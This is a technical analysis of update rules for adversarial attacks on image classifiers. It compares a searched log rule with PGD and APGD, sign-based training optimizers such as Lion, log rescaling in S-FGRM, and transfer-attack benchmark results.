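The three-pixel image from the discussion of the sign rule had gradients of 0.100, −0.020 and 0.005. Halfway through the attack, the log rule moves these pixels by +0.405, −0.693 and +0.405. The middle pixel moves farthest because its gradient is negative, even though that gradient is only a fifth as large as the first pixel's. Like the sign rule, the log rule does not depend on the gradient's scale, which is convenient when an attacker applies it to a new network.

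Wang and colleagues do not report the η they chose for each network, but 0.01 is one of the values they tried. With η = 0.01, a pixel with a positive gradient rises by 1.7 pixel levels at step 10 and one with a negative gradient falls by 9.5, while the attack limits each pixel to within eight levels of its original value. By step 50, the moves are 1.0 level up and 1.8 levels down. Over the last ten steps combined, no pixel can move more than a quarter of a level. Averaged over the whole schedule, the upward move is 0.376η and the downward move is 1.386η, almost four times as large.

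The imbalance matters most for a pixel whose best value lies inside the box. Early in the attack, one downward move takes such a pixel well below its best value, and it then needs five or six small upward moves to return, so it spends most of its time too low. As c falls, the upward and downward moves become nearly equal in size and the pixel can settle. A pixel whose gradient keeps the same sign still reaches the correct edge of the box, but it takes longer going up than down.

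### The other two versions

The linear version differs only in its schedule. RMSprop divides each pixel's gradient by the square root of a running average of its square, which is positive, so the sign is still the sign of g. With linear decay, the steps start smaller than the cosine version's and stay useful for longer. The moves are +0.642 and −2.303 at step 10, match the cosine version's at step 50, and are +0.095 and −0.105 at step 90.

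The cubic version includes the gradient's magnitude, but at the sizes typical of an attack it has almost no effect. If raising a pixel by one level changes the loss by 0.0001, the gradient on the 0-to-1 scale is about 0.026, its cube is about 0.00002, and exp(g³) is 1.00002. Even a gradient of −0.1 changes the move at step 10 only from −3.710 to −3.752. The magnitude matters only when 1 − c is no larger than about |g|³, which happens at the very start. If c is exactly 1 and g is small and negative, the output is approximately 3 log|g|. A gradient of −0.1 then gives −6.9 and a gradient of −0.01 gives −13.8, so the weaker gradient produces the longer move. At η = 0.01 both moves overshoot the box, and projection makes them equal.

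The search's filters could not detect this near-duplicate because they used Gaussian numbers, which are often larger than 1. For g = 2 and c = 0.5, the cubic version returns 8.0, while the cosine version returns 0.405. Although the two versions look very different on random test vectors, they behave like the same rule on an image classifier's gradients, so the two published versions are in practice one rule with two schedules. The results table has a single column for the discovered rule, so readers cannot compare the versions.

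### The first step and the direction of the shift

If the step counter starts at 0, the decay starts at exactly 1. A pixel with a positive gradient then moves by log 2, or 0.693, but for a negative gradient the formula gives log 0, which is minus infinity. The attack still works because projection immediately returns the pixel to the lower edge of the box. The first step therefore acts as the fast gradient sign method for pixels with negative gradients and as a short sign step for the rest. If the counter starts at 1, the negative move is −8.307, which at η = 0.01 is 21 levels and also leaves the pixel at the lower edge. The two cases differ when η is small. At η = 0.001, starting at 1 moves the pixel only about two levels, while starting at 0 still moves it to the edge.

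Whether the common shift darkens or brightens the image depends on how the code defines the loss. An attack can add the rule's output while climbing the loss, or subtract it while descending the negative of the loss. PGD makes identical moves in both cases. The log rule does not, because reversing the gradient turns log|c + s| into log|c − s|, and subtracting that gives

−log|c − s| = s artanh(c) − ½ log(1 − c²).

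The sign part stays the same and the shift changes direction, so the image brightens. Wang and colleagues subtract the update in their general formula and add it in their formula for PGD. The instructions in their public code cover the digit task but not the attack, so they don't show which convention produced the published results.

Under either convention, every pixel with a non-zero gradient still moves in the direction that raises the loss. Because log(1 + c) is positive, the shift is always smaller than the sign part, so it can shorten a pixel's move but never reverse it.

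### What the Gaussian test measures

The same decomposition explains why the log rule passes the filter. For a long vector of standard Gaussian numbers, the average magnitude is √(2/π), about 0.798, and positive and negative entries are equally common. The shift therefore adds length to the step without bringing it any closer to the gradient. The expected cosine is approximately

0.798 × artanh(c) / √(artanh²(c) + ¼ log²(1 − c²)).

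The plain sign rule has no shift and scores 0.798. The log rule scores 0.66 at step 10, 0.77 at step 50 and 0.80 at step 90. Its score cannot fall below 0.564 because the sign part is always larger than the shift, so it stays well above the threshold of 0.15 throughout the decay.

Passing this test is weak evidence that a rule is a strong attack. The unmodified gradient gets the maximum score of 1, although the sign step works better under a per-pixel budget. The threshold is low and removes only hopeless rules. The remaining rules were ranked entirely by their attacks on Carmon2019.

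Gaussian vectors also hide any effect of the shift on the loss. In a linear approximation, one step of the log rule changes the loss by

η × [artanh(c) Σ|gᵢ| + ½ log(1 − c²) Σgᵢ].

The second sum is negligible compared with the first when the gradients are random, but it may not be on a real image. The rule does not adapt the shift to the image, so the shift helps the attack when darkening the whole image would raise the loss and weakens it when brightening would.

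### Decay, early steps or asymmetry

The log rule fools 52 more of the 10,000 test images than PGD does on Carmon2019. Three features could explain the difference, but Wang and colleagues report no experiment that separates their effects.

Decay is the most likely source of the log rule's gain, because shrinking steps overshoot less than fixed sign steps. APGD also shrinks its steps but treats positive and negative gradients alike, and it came within 13 images of the log rule on the same network. This suggests that an attack can get most of the gain without the asymmetry. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of decay, because APGD also uses momentum and returns to the best point it has found.

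The shape of the decay may also matter. The attacker retunes η for each rule, so the relevant comparison is between the relative sizes of the steps. Between steps 10 and 50, artanh(c) falls by a factor of 4.0, while c falls only by a factor of 2.0. The log rule therefore crosses large parts of the box in its first steps and leaves more of the run for fine adjustment. A search that scored attacks of only 20 steps would tend to favor rapid early progress. The benefit could be smaller in an attack of 100 steps, where even ordinary sign steps of two levels have ample time to reach the edge.

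The asymmetry is the hardest part of the rule to justify. Early in the attack, pixels with negative gradients account for most of the change, so the rule partly updates one group of pixels at a time. This could help if moving every pixel at once overshoots. But there is no general reason to expect darkening to fool a classifier more than brightening. The shift looks like a by-product of putting a decay and a sign inside the same logarithm.

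An ablation, an experiment that removes one component at a time, could settle the matter with five rules:

| Rule | Do steps shrink? | Extra-steep early decay? | Common shift? |
|---|---|---|---|
| sign(g), as in PGD | No | No | No |
| c × sign(g) | Yes | No | No |
| artanh(c) × sign(g) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Searched log rule | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Log rule with the shift reversed | Yes | Yes | Yes, opposite direction |

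The difference between rows 1 and 2 would measure the effect of decay, between rows 2 and 3 the effect of the steeper start, and between rows 3 and 4 the effect of the shift. Row 5 would show whether the shift's direction matters, and therefore whether the ambiguity in the sign convention matters. All five rows would need the same starting points, loss and number of steps, and a finer grid for η than nine widely spaced values. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their simple grid may underestimate some rules. Counting steps from 1 would avoid the infinite value of artanh(1).

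The differences would probably be tenths of a percentage point, so the comparison should also use several random starts and record which images each rule attacks successfully. A lead of 13 images in a single run could come from the starting point or step size.

### Signs in searches for training rules

In *Neural Optimizer Search with Reinforcement Learning*, Bello, Zoph and colleagues (2017) searched for rules to train networks, not to attack them. They used a recurrent network to generate formulas from much the same pieces that Wang and colleagues later adopted. They trained a small two-layer image classifier with each formula for five passes through the data, and used the resulting accuracy as the reward for improving the formulas the network generated. The search needed more than 10,000 evaluations to find good rules.

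Many of its best formulas contained sign(g) × sign(m), where m is a running average of past gradients. The product is +1 when the current gradient agrees with the recent trend and −1 when it does not. Bello and colleagues built two families on it:

PowerSign: α^(f(t) sign(g) sign(m)) × g,
AddSign: (α + f(t) sign(g) sign(m)) × g.

Here f(t) is either 1 or a decay schedule. With α = e and no decay, PowerSign multiplies a gradient by 2.72 when the signs agree and by 0.37 when they disagree. In the same two cases, AddSign with α = 1 doubles the gradient or cancels it. Both rules use the signs only to rescale the gradient, whereas the searched log rule discards the gradient's magnitude. As f(t) falls to zero, PowerSign and AddSign become plain gradient steps, while the log rule's steps shrink to zero.

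When Bello and colleagues trained a larger network on CIFAR-10 without a schedule for the learning rate (the training counterpart of η), PowerSign with linear decay reached 93.4% test accuracy and ordinary gradient descent reached 92.3%. When they gave both rules a cosine schedule that shrank the learning rate over time, PowerSign with linear decay reached 95.2% and gradient descent 95.3%. PowerSign's lead disappeared once gradient descent could also shrink its steps. The log rule's advantage over PGD could have the same explanation, since PGD's step size stayed fixed.

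Like the cubic attack rule, one of the better formulas from the 2017 search contains a component that has little effect. It multiplies a running average of gradients by exp(g³), which stays near 1 when gradients are small. An automated search does not select against a component that does no harm unless the score penalizes length.

*Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (2023) handled such leftovers more carefully. Its search evolved short programs instead of formulas, starting from AdamW, a common training rule, and making random changes. It cost about 3,000 days of computing on a single TPU chip, compared with one day on a graphics card for the attack search. The winning program still contained unnecessary functions, including a hyperbolic cosine, an arcsine and a clip. The researchers removed them, checked that quality did not fall, and found that three of the remaining statements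 amounted to a single sign function. The simplified rule is Lion, short for EvoLved Sign Momentum:

u = 0.9m + 0.1g,
w ← w − η(sign(u) + λw),
m ← 0.99m + 0.01g.

Here w denotes the network's weights, and λ controls weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero. Apart from this pull, every weight moves by exactly η, as a pixel does under PGD.

*Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* also tested whether Lion needed two different averaging factors, 0.9 and 0.99. With a single factor, the ImageNet accuracy of a small vision transformer, a newer type of image network, fell from 79.46% to about 78.2%, below AdamW's 78.89%. PowerSign and AddSign reached about 77.4%. These two rules had been found on a small convolutional network and did not carry over well to a different architecture, even after thorough tuning of the learning rate and weight decay. To screen out rules that worked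 only on small tasks, the paper selected its own rules in stages, on tasks 10 and 100 times larger than those used in the search. The attack search had no such intermediate stage.

It also criticises the earlier searches because they supply ready-made running averages. A search that cannot change how a rule uses past gradients could not have found Lion. Wang and colleagues list the same limitation. Their inputs for attacks also leave out the loss and earlier versions of the image, so no expression in the space could reproduce APGD, which uses both. The log rule is the best formula with a fixed schedule that the search found, and the search could not consider steps that respond to the attack's progress.

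Lion remains in use as an alternative to AdamW. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of training rules for language models, notes that Lion stores one running average per weight instead of two but depends strongly on the learning rate and weight decay. In the original experiments, Lion showed little or no advantage on some tasks with very large datasets.

Two explanations for the usefulness of signs in training have different implications for attacks. One concerns geometry. Lion's weight update can be rearranged as

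w ← (1 − ηλ)w + ηλ × (−sign(u)/λ),

a weighted average of the current weights and a corner of a box that extends 1/λ in each direction around zero. This is a Frank–Wolfe step, as *LionMuon* (2026) points out, and *Cautious Weight Decay* (2025) likewise describes Lion as minimising the training loss with no weight allowed outside that box. The attack has the same structure, with the box centred on the original image, so the optimality argument for signs under a per-pixel limit applies to both. In training, though, the box follows from the choice of weight decay, while in an attack the perturbation budget fixes it in advance.

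The other explanation is that taking the sign limits the damage from noisy gradients. Training estimates each gradient from a small random batch of examples, and an occasional batch can produce an extremely large value. *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) proves convergence rates for Lion and simpler sign rules under this kind of noise. A white-box attack on an ordinary classifier doesn't have this noise, because the network computes the exact gradient for the image under attack. The success of sign rules in training is therefore only partial evidence for using them in attacks, and none of these training rules supports the log rule's particular schedule or shift.

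## Using logarithms to compress gradient magnitudes

Log rescaling keeps the sign of each pixel's gradient but moves pixels with larger gradients farther. The logarithm compresses magnitudes that differ by factors of thousands into a narrow range. The method shares little with the searched log rule except the logarithm, because that rule ignores magnitudes. Log rescaling is meant to help adversarial examples transfer from a surrogate model to a target whose gradients are unavailable. In published tests it usually helps, but much less than averaging the gradients of several nearby images.

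### The argument for keeping magnitudes

The argument builds on the objection that the sign function discards magnitudes and so turns the step away from the surrogate's gradient. The further claim is that a step closer to the surrogate's gradient would also be closer to the target's, and so more likely to fool the target.

Cheng and colleagues measure the turn by the cosine of the angle between the sign step and the gradient,

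cos(sign(g), g) = ‖g‖₁ / (√n ‖g‖₂),

where n is the number of pixels. The cosine is 1 if all pixels have gradients of the same magnitude and approaches 1/√n if one pixel dominates. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Staircase Sign Method for Boosting Adversarial Attacks*, measured an average of 0.64 over 1,000 images, using three ImageNet networks together as the surrogate. Gaussian random numbers give 0.80. The magnitudes in these gradients were therefore more uneven than Gaussian ones, and the sign function discarded real variation.

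It is harder to show that the surrogate's gradient magnitudes are useful for attacking another model. Suppose an image has two pixels and the surrogate's gradient is (3, 1). If the target's gradient is (3, −1), the surrogate has the wrong sign on its weaker pixel. A step along the surrogate's gradient then has a cosine of 0.80 with the target's gradient, compared with 0.45 for the sign step. If the target's gradient is instead (1, 3), both signs are right but the magnitudes are reversed, and the cosines are 0.60 for the gradient step and 0.89 for the sign step. Keeping magnitudes helps when the surrogate's sign errors fall on its weak pixels, and hurts when the two models agree on signs but differ on which pixels have large gradients.

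### Gradient alignment under a per-pixel limit

Demontis and colleagues provide the usual theoretical support for the argument. In the linear approximation, an attacker with an l2 budget who follows the surrogate's gradient ĝ raises the loss of a target with gradient g by

ε ‖g‖₂ cos(ĝ, g).

An attacker with white-box access to the target would gain ε‖g‖₂. The cosine, which they call gradient alignment, is therefore the fraction of this gain that the transferred attack achieves. They tested this under an l2 budget on classifiers that tell handwritten 8s from 9s, and under an l1 budget on Android malware detectors. Attacks lost less strength when transferred between models with better-aligned gradients.

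This is good evidence for choosing a surrogate whose gradients resemble the target's. It is weaker evidence for changing the update rule, because the experiments compared pairs of models and did not include a per-pixel budget. Demontis and colleagues note that the measure changes slightly for other budgets. Under a per-pixel limit, the best linear step on the surrogate is ε sign(ĝ), and the surviving fraction becomes

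Σ sign(ĝᵢ) gᵢ / Σ |gᵢ|.

The result depends on whether the two models' gradients have the same sign at each pixel, weighted by the magnitude of the target's gradient there. The surrogate's gradient magnitudes no longer affect it.

The attacker could still use the surrogate's magnitudes to judge which signs to trust, since a pixel with a tiny surrogate gradient may well have the opposite sign on the target. But in the linear approximation, shortening that pixel's move raises the target's expected loss only if the surrogate's sign does more harm than good on average. If the sign is even slightly better than chance, the full move is still best. If it is exactly at chance, the move has no average effect on the loss, so shortening it raises the cosine without raising the target's loss. A higher cosine is useful under an l2 budget, where every move uses part of a total shared by all pixels. Under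 a per-pixel budget, allowance left unused on one pixel cannot go to another.

Zhang and colleagues found that their staircase rule, which weights pixels by the rank of their gradients, raised the cosine between the update step and the surrogate's gradient from 0.64 to 0.84. It also raised the step's cosine with the gradient of the target, a network left out of the surrogate, by 37.8% on average. They still warn against pushing the first cosine to 1, because the models are only similar and the step would overfit to the surrogate. Their measurements don't show how much of the improvement raises the target's loss and how much comes from shrinking pixel changes that had little effect on it.

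Any advantage of using magnitudes under this budget must therefore come largely from the curvature of real losses, which the linear picture omits. A ten-step attack computes a new gradient at each step, and pointless moves can carry the image into regions where the next gradient is less useful.

### How log rescaling works

The rule comes from *Sampling-based Fast Gradient Rescaling Method for Highly Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, in which Han, Liu and colleagues combine it with sampling under the name S-FGRM. It has three stages. The rule takes log₂|g| for every pixel, standardises the results by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation, and passes them through the sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. It then restores the sign and multiplies by a constant c, usually 2:

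rescale(g) = c sign(g) σ(z), with z = (log₂|g| − mean) / standard deviation.

With c = 2, a pixel whose log magnitude equals the mean has z = 0 and moves the same distance as under the sign rule. A pixel one standard deviation above the mean moves 1.46 times as far, and a pixel one standard deviation below it moves 0.54 times as far. No pixel moves more than twice as far as it would under the sign rule.

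Han and colleagues illustrate the logarithmic rule with a gradient of (0.8, 10⁻⁸). The sign rule gives (1, 1), although the second pixel hardly matters. The base-2 logarithms are −0.32 and −26.58, with a mean of −13.45 and a standard deviation of 13.13. The standardised values are +1 and −1, so the logarithmic rule returns (1.46, 0.54). They say this preserves the relative magnitude of the original gradients.

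The example does not show that. Standardising any two unequal numbers gives +1 and −1, so every pair of unequal magnitudes produces the same output. A gradient of (0.8, 0.79) also becomes (1.46, 0.54). Rescaling reduces the angle between step and gradient from 45 degrees to 20 for the original pair, but increases it from less than half a degree to 24 for the nearly equal pair.

Multiplying every gradient by a constant adds the same amount to every logarithm, and raising every magnitude to a power multiplies every logarithm by the same number. Standardisation removes both changes, so log rescaling preserves the order of the magnitudes and the relative spacing of their logarithms, but not how widely they spread. Even in a real image, the weights can be identical whether the largest gradient magnitude is twice the smallest or a million times the smallest.

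A little algebra also shows that the logarithm mostly disappears. Let G be the geometric mean of the magnitudes and s the standard deviation of their natural logarithms. The exponential inside the sigmoid undoes the logarithm, leaving

rescale(g) = c sign(g) |g|ᵖ / (|g|ᵖ + Gᵖ), where p = 1/s.

For Gaussian gradients, p is about 0.9. Weak pixels then move almost in proportion to their gradients, much as in a gradient step, while strong ones approach the ceiling c, much as in a sign step. The image's typical gradient sets where the changeover happens. For these gradients, the update's cosine with the gradient is about 0.93, compared with 0.80 for the sign rule. Log rescaling never reverses a pixel's direction, so it cannot correct a wrong sign.

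### Sampling accounts for most of the gain

S-FGRM's other component changes the gradient before the attack applies the update rule. At each step, the attack computes the gradient at the current image, then adds random noise 12 times, each time to the previous noisy image, and computes the gradient after each addition. It averages all 13 gradients. Averaging can change a pixel's sign as well as its magnitude, and it smooths out features of the surrogate's loss that exist only near one point. That fits the finding by Demontis and colleagues that surrogates with less variable losses are better sources of transferable examples.

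Han and colleagues tested both components on 1,000 ImageNet images with a budget of 16 levels and ten steps of 1.6 levels. The table shows success rates for examples made on Inception-v3. Every attack in the table also used momentum and three transformations that resize, shift and rescale the image before the gradient is computed. The defended target, Inc-v3ens3, is an Inception-v3 network trained partly on adversarial examples made on other networks.

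| Attack | Inception-v4, undefended | ResNet-101, undefended | Inc-v3ens3, defended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign rule | 84.0% | 78.1% | 68.2% |
| Sign rule with sampling | 91.9% | 88.9% | 86.9% |
| Log rescaling with sampling | 93.3% | 88.4% | 88.9% |

On the defended network, sampling accounted for 18.7 of the 20.7 points gained, and log rescaling accounted for the other 2.0. The sampling method mattered little there, since an older method that averages 20 gradients under Gaussian noise reached 86.3% with the sign rule. On ResNet-101, replacing the sign with log rescaling lowered success slightly.

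A two-point difference is also within the variation between the paper's own experiments. In another comparison, the attack in the first row has a success rate of 64.7% on Inc-v3ens3 instead of 68.2%. The random transformations may explain the difference. Still, log rescaling improved on sampling alone with all four surrogates, by 1.1 to 3.2 points on this target, so a small benefit seems more likely than none.

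The benefit was larger in simpler attacks. Without momentum, transformations or sampling, log rescaling raised the success rate from 21.7% to 31.4% on Inception-v4 and from 5.0% to 7.3% on Inc-v3ens3. With sampling alone, it raised the rates from 43.9% to 60.3% and from 20.1% to 30.4%, respectively. This may be because log rescaling takes smaller steps on pixels with small gradients, whose signs often flip from step to step. Momentum already damps this oscillation, so rescaling has less effect when momentum is used.

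An earlier version of the work raises a further doubt about how much the weighting matters. The 2022 version prints a different formula,

rescale(g) = ln(1 + minmax(−log₂|g|)),

where minmax stretches the values to run from 0 to 1. The minus sign gives the smallest gradients the largest weights. For magnitudes of 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2, the weights are 0.69, 0.41 and 0. The formula also omits the gradient's sign, without which the attack could not work, so it may contain misprints. The reported success rates were nonetheless close to those of the 2023 version: 83.5% and 82.0% on Inception-v4, and 39.2% and 44.8% on Inc-v3ens3, both without input transformations. If the experiments really used the inverted weights with the sign restored, then favouring weak pixels worked about as well on the undefended network as favouring strong ones. If the formula is a misprint, the similarity means little.

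### The rescale factor and clipping

Han and colleagues also varied c, this time without sampling. Examples again came from Inception-v3, with momentum and input transformations.

| Rule | Inception-v4, undefended | Inc-v3ens3, defended |
|---|---|---|
| Sign rule | 83.3% | 64.7% |
| Log rescaling, c = 2 | 86.2% | 67.5% |
| Log rescaling, c = 3 | 86.2% | 62.6% |
| Log rescaling, c = 4 | 86.3% | 58.9% |
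| Log rescaling, c = 5 | 87.2% | 54.7% |

Raising c from 2 to 5 increased success on the undefended network by one point but reduced it on the defended network by almost 13 points. That left it ten points below the sign rule on the defended network. The same pattern appeared with the other three surrogates on Inc-v3ens3. An attacker who tuned c on undefended networks could therefore choose a value that works much worse than no rescaling against a defended network.

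Han and colleagues suggest that clipping (also called projection) is the cause, because a larger c pushes more pixels to the edge of the permitted box. The factor c multiplies every pixel's move equally, so before clipping it changes the length of the step but not the pixels' relative weights. The next table shows the effect for steps of 1.6 levels and a limit of 16, assuming a pixel's gradient keeps its sign and its log magnitude stays at the same distance from the mean.

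| Log magnitude relative to the mean | Move per step, c = 2 | Steps to reach the edge, c = 2 | Move per step, c = 5 | Steps to reach the edge, c = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations above | 2.8 levels | 6 | 7.0 levels | 3 |
| 1 above | 2.3 levels | 7 | 5.8 levels | 3 |
| Equal | 1.6 levels | 10 | 4.0 levels | 4 |
| 1 below | 0.9 levels | more than 10 | 2.2 levels | 8 |
| 2 below | 0.4 levels | more than 10 | 1.0 level | more than 10 |

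At c = 2, a pixel one standard deviation below the mean ends about 8.6 levels from its original value, while an average pixel reaches the limit of 16. At c = 5, both reach the limit, so clipping removes the difference that rescaling introduced, and the final image resembles one made with long sign steps.

That accounts for the loss of any benefit from rescaling, but it cannot be the whole explanation. The attack makes each set of altered images once and tests it on all the targets, so the images that succeeded more often on Inception-v4 were the same ones that succeeded less often on Inc-v3ens3. The two networks therefore responded differently to the same clipped images. Long steps may fit the images more closely to patterns that ordinarily trained networks share and that this defended network has learned to ignore. Running the sign rule with steps of four levels would test this by matching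 the average step length at c = 5 without any weighting. The published comparison used steps of 1.6 levels for the sign rule.

### Other ways of keeping magnitudes

The staircase rule replaces the logarithm with ranks. It sorts the pixels by gradient magnitude into 64 equal groups and assigns weights that rise evenly from 1/64 for the weakest group to 127/64 for the strongest. The weights average 1, so the average change per pixel is the same as in a sign step. Zhang and colleagues mostly tested targeted attacks, which must produce one chosen wrong label and are harder than attacks that accept any error. Examples made on eight networks, two of them defended, succeeded on Inc-v3ens3 13.4% of the time with the sign rule and 29.9% with the staircase. In the strongest attack they tried, the staircase's lead shrank to about four points, 60.3% against 56.0%. Han and colleagues found that the staircase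 did slightly worse than log rescaling on Inception-v4, at 85.6%, and better on Inc-v3ens3, at 70.7%. They present speed as their rule's advantage, since it needs no sorting. Zhang and colleagues consider the extra computation for ranking negligible compared with computing the gradient.

The fast gradient non-sign method (FGNM) of Cheng and colleagues discards the sign function and uses the gradient itself, stretched so that its Euclidean length equals that of a sign step:

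step = α g × ‖sign(g)‖₂ / ‖g‖₂.

This gives the largest linear gain possible for a step of that Euclidean length, but only until a pixel reaches the edge of the box is that guaranteed. In the three-pixel image with gradients of 0.100, −0.020 and 0.005 per level, a limit of 16 levels and ten steps of 1.6, FGNM moves the pixels by 2.7, −0.54 and 0.14 levels per step. It gains 0.28 per step, compared with 0.20 for the sign rule. The first pixel reaches the edge at the sixth step, after which FGNM gains almost nothing. The sign rule overtakes it at the ninth step and finishes with a total gain of 2.00 against 1.72. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that clipping complicates their analysis and argue only qualitatively that a partly clipped gradient is still better than a sign.

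In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, FGNM raised the transfer rate of a plain iterative attack from Inception-v3 to Inception-v4 from 29.4% to 41.9%. A second version with an adjustable scale reached 48.7%, but they tuned the scale on the same target networks, separately for undefended and defended ones. When the attack used momentum, the basic version raised the rate by only about one point, from 55.1% to 56.2%. With both momentum and input transformations, the sign rule reached 67.3% on Inc-v3ens3, and the two FGNM versions reached 66.7% and 67.2%. Cheng and colleagues' explanation is that accumulated gradients are so large that most pixels end up clipped, but their formula divides by the gradient's length, so its overall size cancels. A more likely cause is that momentum keeps the same few pixels dominant from one step to the next, so those pixels reach the clipping limit early and the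 others barely move.

*Making Adversarial Examples More Transferable and Indistinguishable* (Zou, Duan and colleagues, 2020) replaces the sign function with the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, which is nearly proportional to small inputs and levels off at 1 or −1 for large ones. Its shape is similar to that of log rescaling, but its inputs are scaled by running averages at each pixel and a fixed constant rather than by the spread of magnitudes across the image. Changing only the sign to tanh raised average success against six defences from 82.0% to 82.4% and reduced the average change per pixel from 10.46 levels to 9.14, so the main benefit was a less visible attack. The full method reached 88.0%, mostly because of a narrower blur applied to the gradient and steps that grow during the attack.

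*Adaptive Perturbation for Adversarial Attack* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) multiplies the raw gradient by a factor γ, which is either fixed in advance or produced at each step by a small neural network that receives the image and its gradient. The factor is one number for the whole image, so it preserves the gradient's relative magnitudes. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of eight levels, the fixed factor raised the success rate of a momentum attack on an adversarially trained network from 21.0% to 23.3%. In the learned version, when the same surrogate supplied the gradients and scored the results, the small network learned to output the largest factor it could. This improved the attack on the surrogate but sharply reduced transfer, so Yuan and colleagues had to use separate surrogates for the two tasks.

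They also offer a proof that raw gradients transfer better. It relies on earlier evidence that examples transfer better when their pixel changes interact less, and it treats the sign function as multiplication by one very large γ. The sign function multiplies each pixel's gradient by a different number, 1/|gᵢ|, so the proof compares short gradient steps with long ones and does not cover the sign rule.

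### Comparisons under equal settings

These results come from papers that each introduced a new rule and chose its settings. In their 2025 survey, Guo and colleagues repeat the criticism of the sign function and describe scaled gradients as better for transfer. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) compared attacks more directly in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*. They reran many attacks with the same 1,000 images, a ResNet-50 surrogate, a budget of 16 levels and ten steps. Some published methods did not beat established baselines.

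The averages below exclude the surrogate. The undefended targets are three convolutional networks and four vision transformers. The defended targets are one adversarially trained network and four defences that clean or randomise the input. This section does not cover whether these defences are sound.

| Attack | Update rule | Averages gradients from several points? | Seven undefended targets | Five defended targets | Adversarially trained target alone |
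|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | Sign | No | 19.6% | 24.6% | 39.7% |
| Staircase | Ranked magnitudes | No | 25.0% | 26.6% | 39.8% |
| MI-FGSM | Sign with momentum | No | 34.3% | 31.5% | 40.6% |
| AI-FGTM | Tanh | No | 31.5% | 30.2% | 40.5% |
| VMI-FGSM | Sign with momentum | Yes | 54.6% | 40.8% | 41.9% |
| EMI-FGSM | Sign with momentum | Yes | 58.3% | 40.6% | 43.6% |
| S-FGRM with momentum | Log rescaling | Yes | 54.7% | 43.7% | 46.4% |
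| GRA | Sign | Yes | 71.7% | 56.6% | 49.7% |

Sampling separates the attacks much more clearly than the update rule does. On both the undefended and defended targets, all four attacks that average several gradients outperform the four that do not. Among the sampling attacks, S-FGRM beats two sign-based ones by about three points on the defended targets, but on the undefended targets it ties with one and loses to the other. GRA, which is also sign-based, beats S-FGRM by 17 points on the undefended targets and 13 on the defended ones. The tanh attack does worse than ordinary momentum with the sign, the reverse of the ranking Zou and colleagues reported for their combined attacks.

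All the attacks use the same budget, surrogate and number of steps, but the sampling attacks need more computation because they compute several gradients per step. The sampling attacks also differ in how they choose their points, so the gap between S-FGRM and the others does not isolate the effect of log rescaling. Comparing the staircase attack with I-FGSM comes closest to a controlled test of magnitudes, since both compute one gradient per step and neither uses momentum. Keeping magnitudes added 5.4 points on the undefended targets and 2.0 on the defended ones.

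On the adversarially trained network, the staircase raised the success rate by 0.1 points, or one image in 1,000. That rate counts every misclassified image, probably including many that the network gets wrong without an attack. This would explain why even the weakest attacks score about 40%, and why the six lowest rates in that column are within four points of each other.

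## Whether a searched rule works on models it was not searched on

The searched log rule carries over to other defended models, but the published test covers only networks that closely resemble the one used in the search. Wang and colleagues selected the rule by attacking Carmon2019 and then ran it on eight more adversarially trained networks, using each network's own gradients. It beat PGD on all eight by about as much as on Carmon2019. Its lead over APGD, the stronger of the two hand-made rules, shrank from 13 images in 10,000 to about five.

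### The nine-model comparison

All nine networks classify CIFAR-10 images, and each attack ran for 100 steps with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The table shows the percentage of the 10,000 test images that each network misclassified after the attack. The last two columns give the log rule's lead as a number of images, where one image is 0.01 percentage points. WRN means wide residual network and RN means ordinary residual network. The numbers after WRN are the network's depth and width.

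| Network | Architecture | PGD | APGD | Log rule | Lead over PGD | Lead over APGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon2019 (search model) | WRN-28-10 | 37.83% | 38.22% | 38.35% | 52 | 13 |
| Gowal2020 | WRN-70-16 | 31.10% | 32.00% | 32.00% | 90 | 0 |
| Gowal2020 | WRN-34-20 | 40.05% | 40.46% | 40.50% | 45 | 4 |
| Gowal2020 | WRN-28-10 | 33.65% | 34.33% | 34.34% | 69 | 1 |
| Sehwag2020 | WRN-28-10 | 40.00% | 40.43% | 40.46% | 46 | 3 |
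| Wu2020 | WRN-28-10 | 36.41% | 36.70% | 36.78% | 37 | 8 |
| Wang2020 | WRN-28-10 | 37.78% | 38.16% | 38.27% | 49 | 11 |
| Engstrom2019 | RN-50 | 47.76% | 48.25% | 48.32% | 56 | 7 |
| Wong2020Fast | RN-18 | 53.69% | 54.11% | 54.19% | 50 | 8 |
| Mean of the eight unseen networks | | 40.06% | 40.56% | 40.61% | 55 | 5 |

On the unseen networks, the log rule leads PGD by an average of 0.55 points and APGD by 0.05 points. The lead over PGD carried over in full, but the lead over APGD fell by more than half, and no unseen network matched the 13-image lead on Carmon2019. Some decline is normal because a search keeps the rule that scored best on its own model, and part of that score may be luck or a fit to that network.

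APGD also beat PGD on every network, by an average of 50 images on the eight unseen networks. Its hand-made rule therefore achieved about nine tenths of the log rule's gain, which fits the view that most of the gain comes from shrinking the steps.

The success rates of the three rules also differ by at most one percentage point on any one network, though they range from 31% to 54% across networks. The comparison can therefore identify a rule that fails on new networks, but it is of little use for ranking the rules that work.

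### Whether five images is a real difference

Wang and colleagues ran each rule once on each network and published only the totals. A proper test would compare the rules image by image. Let a be the number of images on which only the log rule succeeded, and b the number on which only APGD succeeded. The log rule's lead is a − b, but how reliable that lead is also depends on a + b.

On Wong2020Fast, for instance, the lead is eight images, and the published totals fit both a = 8, b = 0 and a = 58, b = 50. Two equally good rules would produce a lead that large, in either direction, less than 1% of the time in the first case and about half the time in the second.

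The log rule led APGD on seven unseen networks and tied on the eighth. If each rule were equally likely to lead on each network, all seven leads would go to the same rule only 1.6% of the time. That calculation assumes the networks are independent, but all eight were tested on the same images and three come from the same project, so the true probability is higher. The pattern still makes pure chance less likely.

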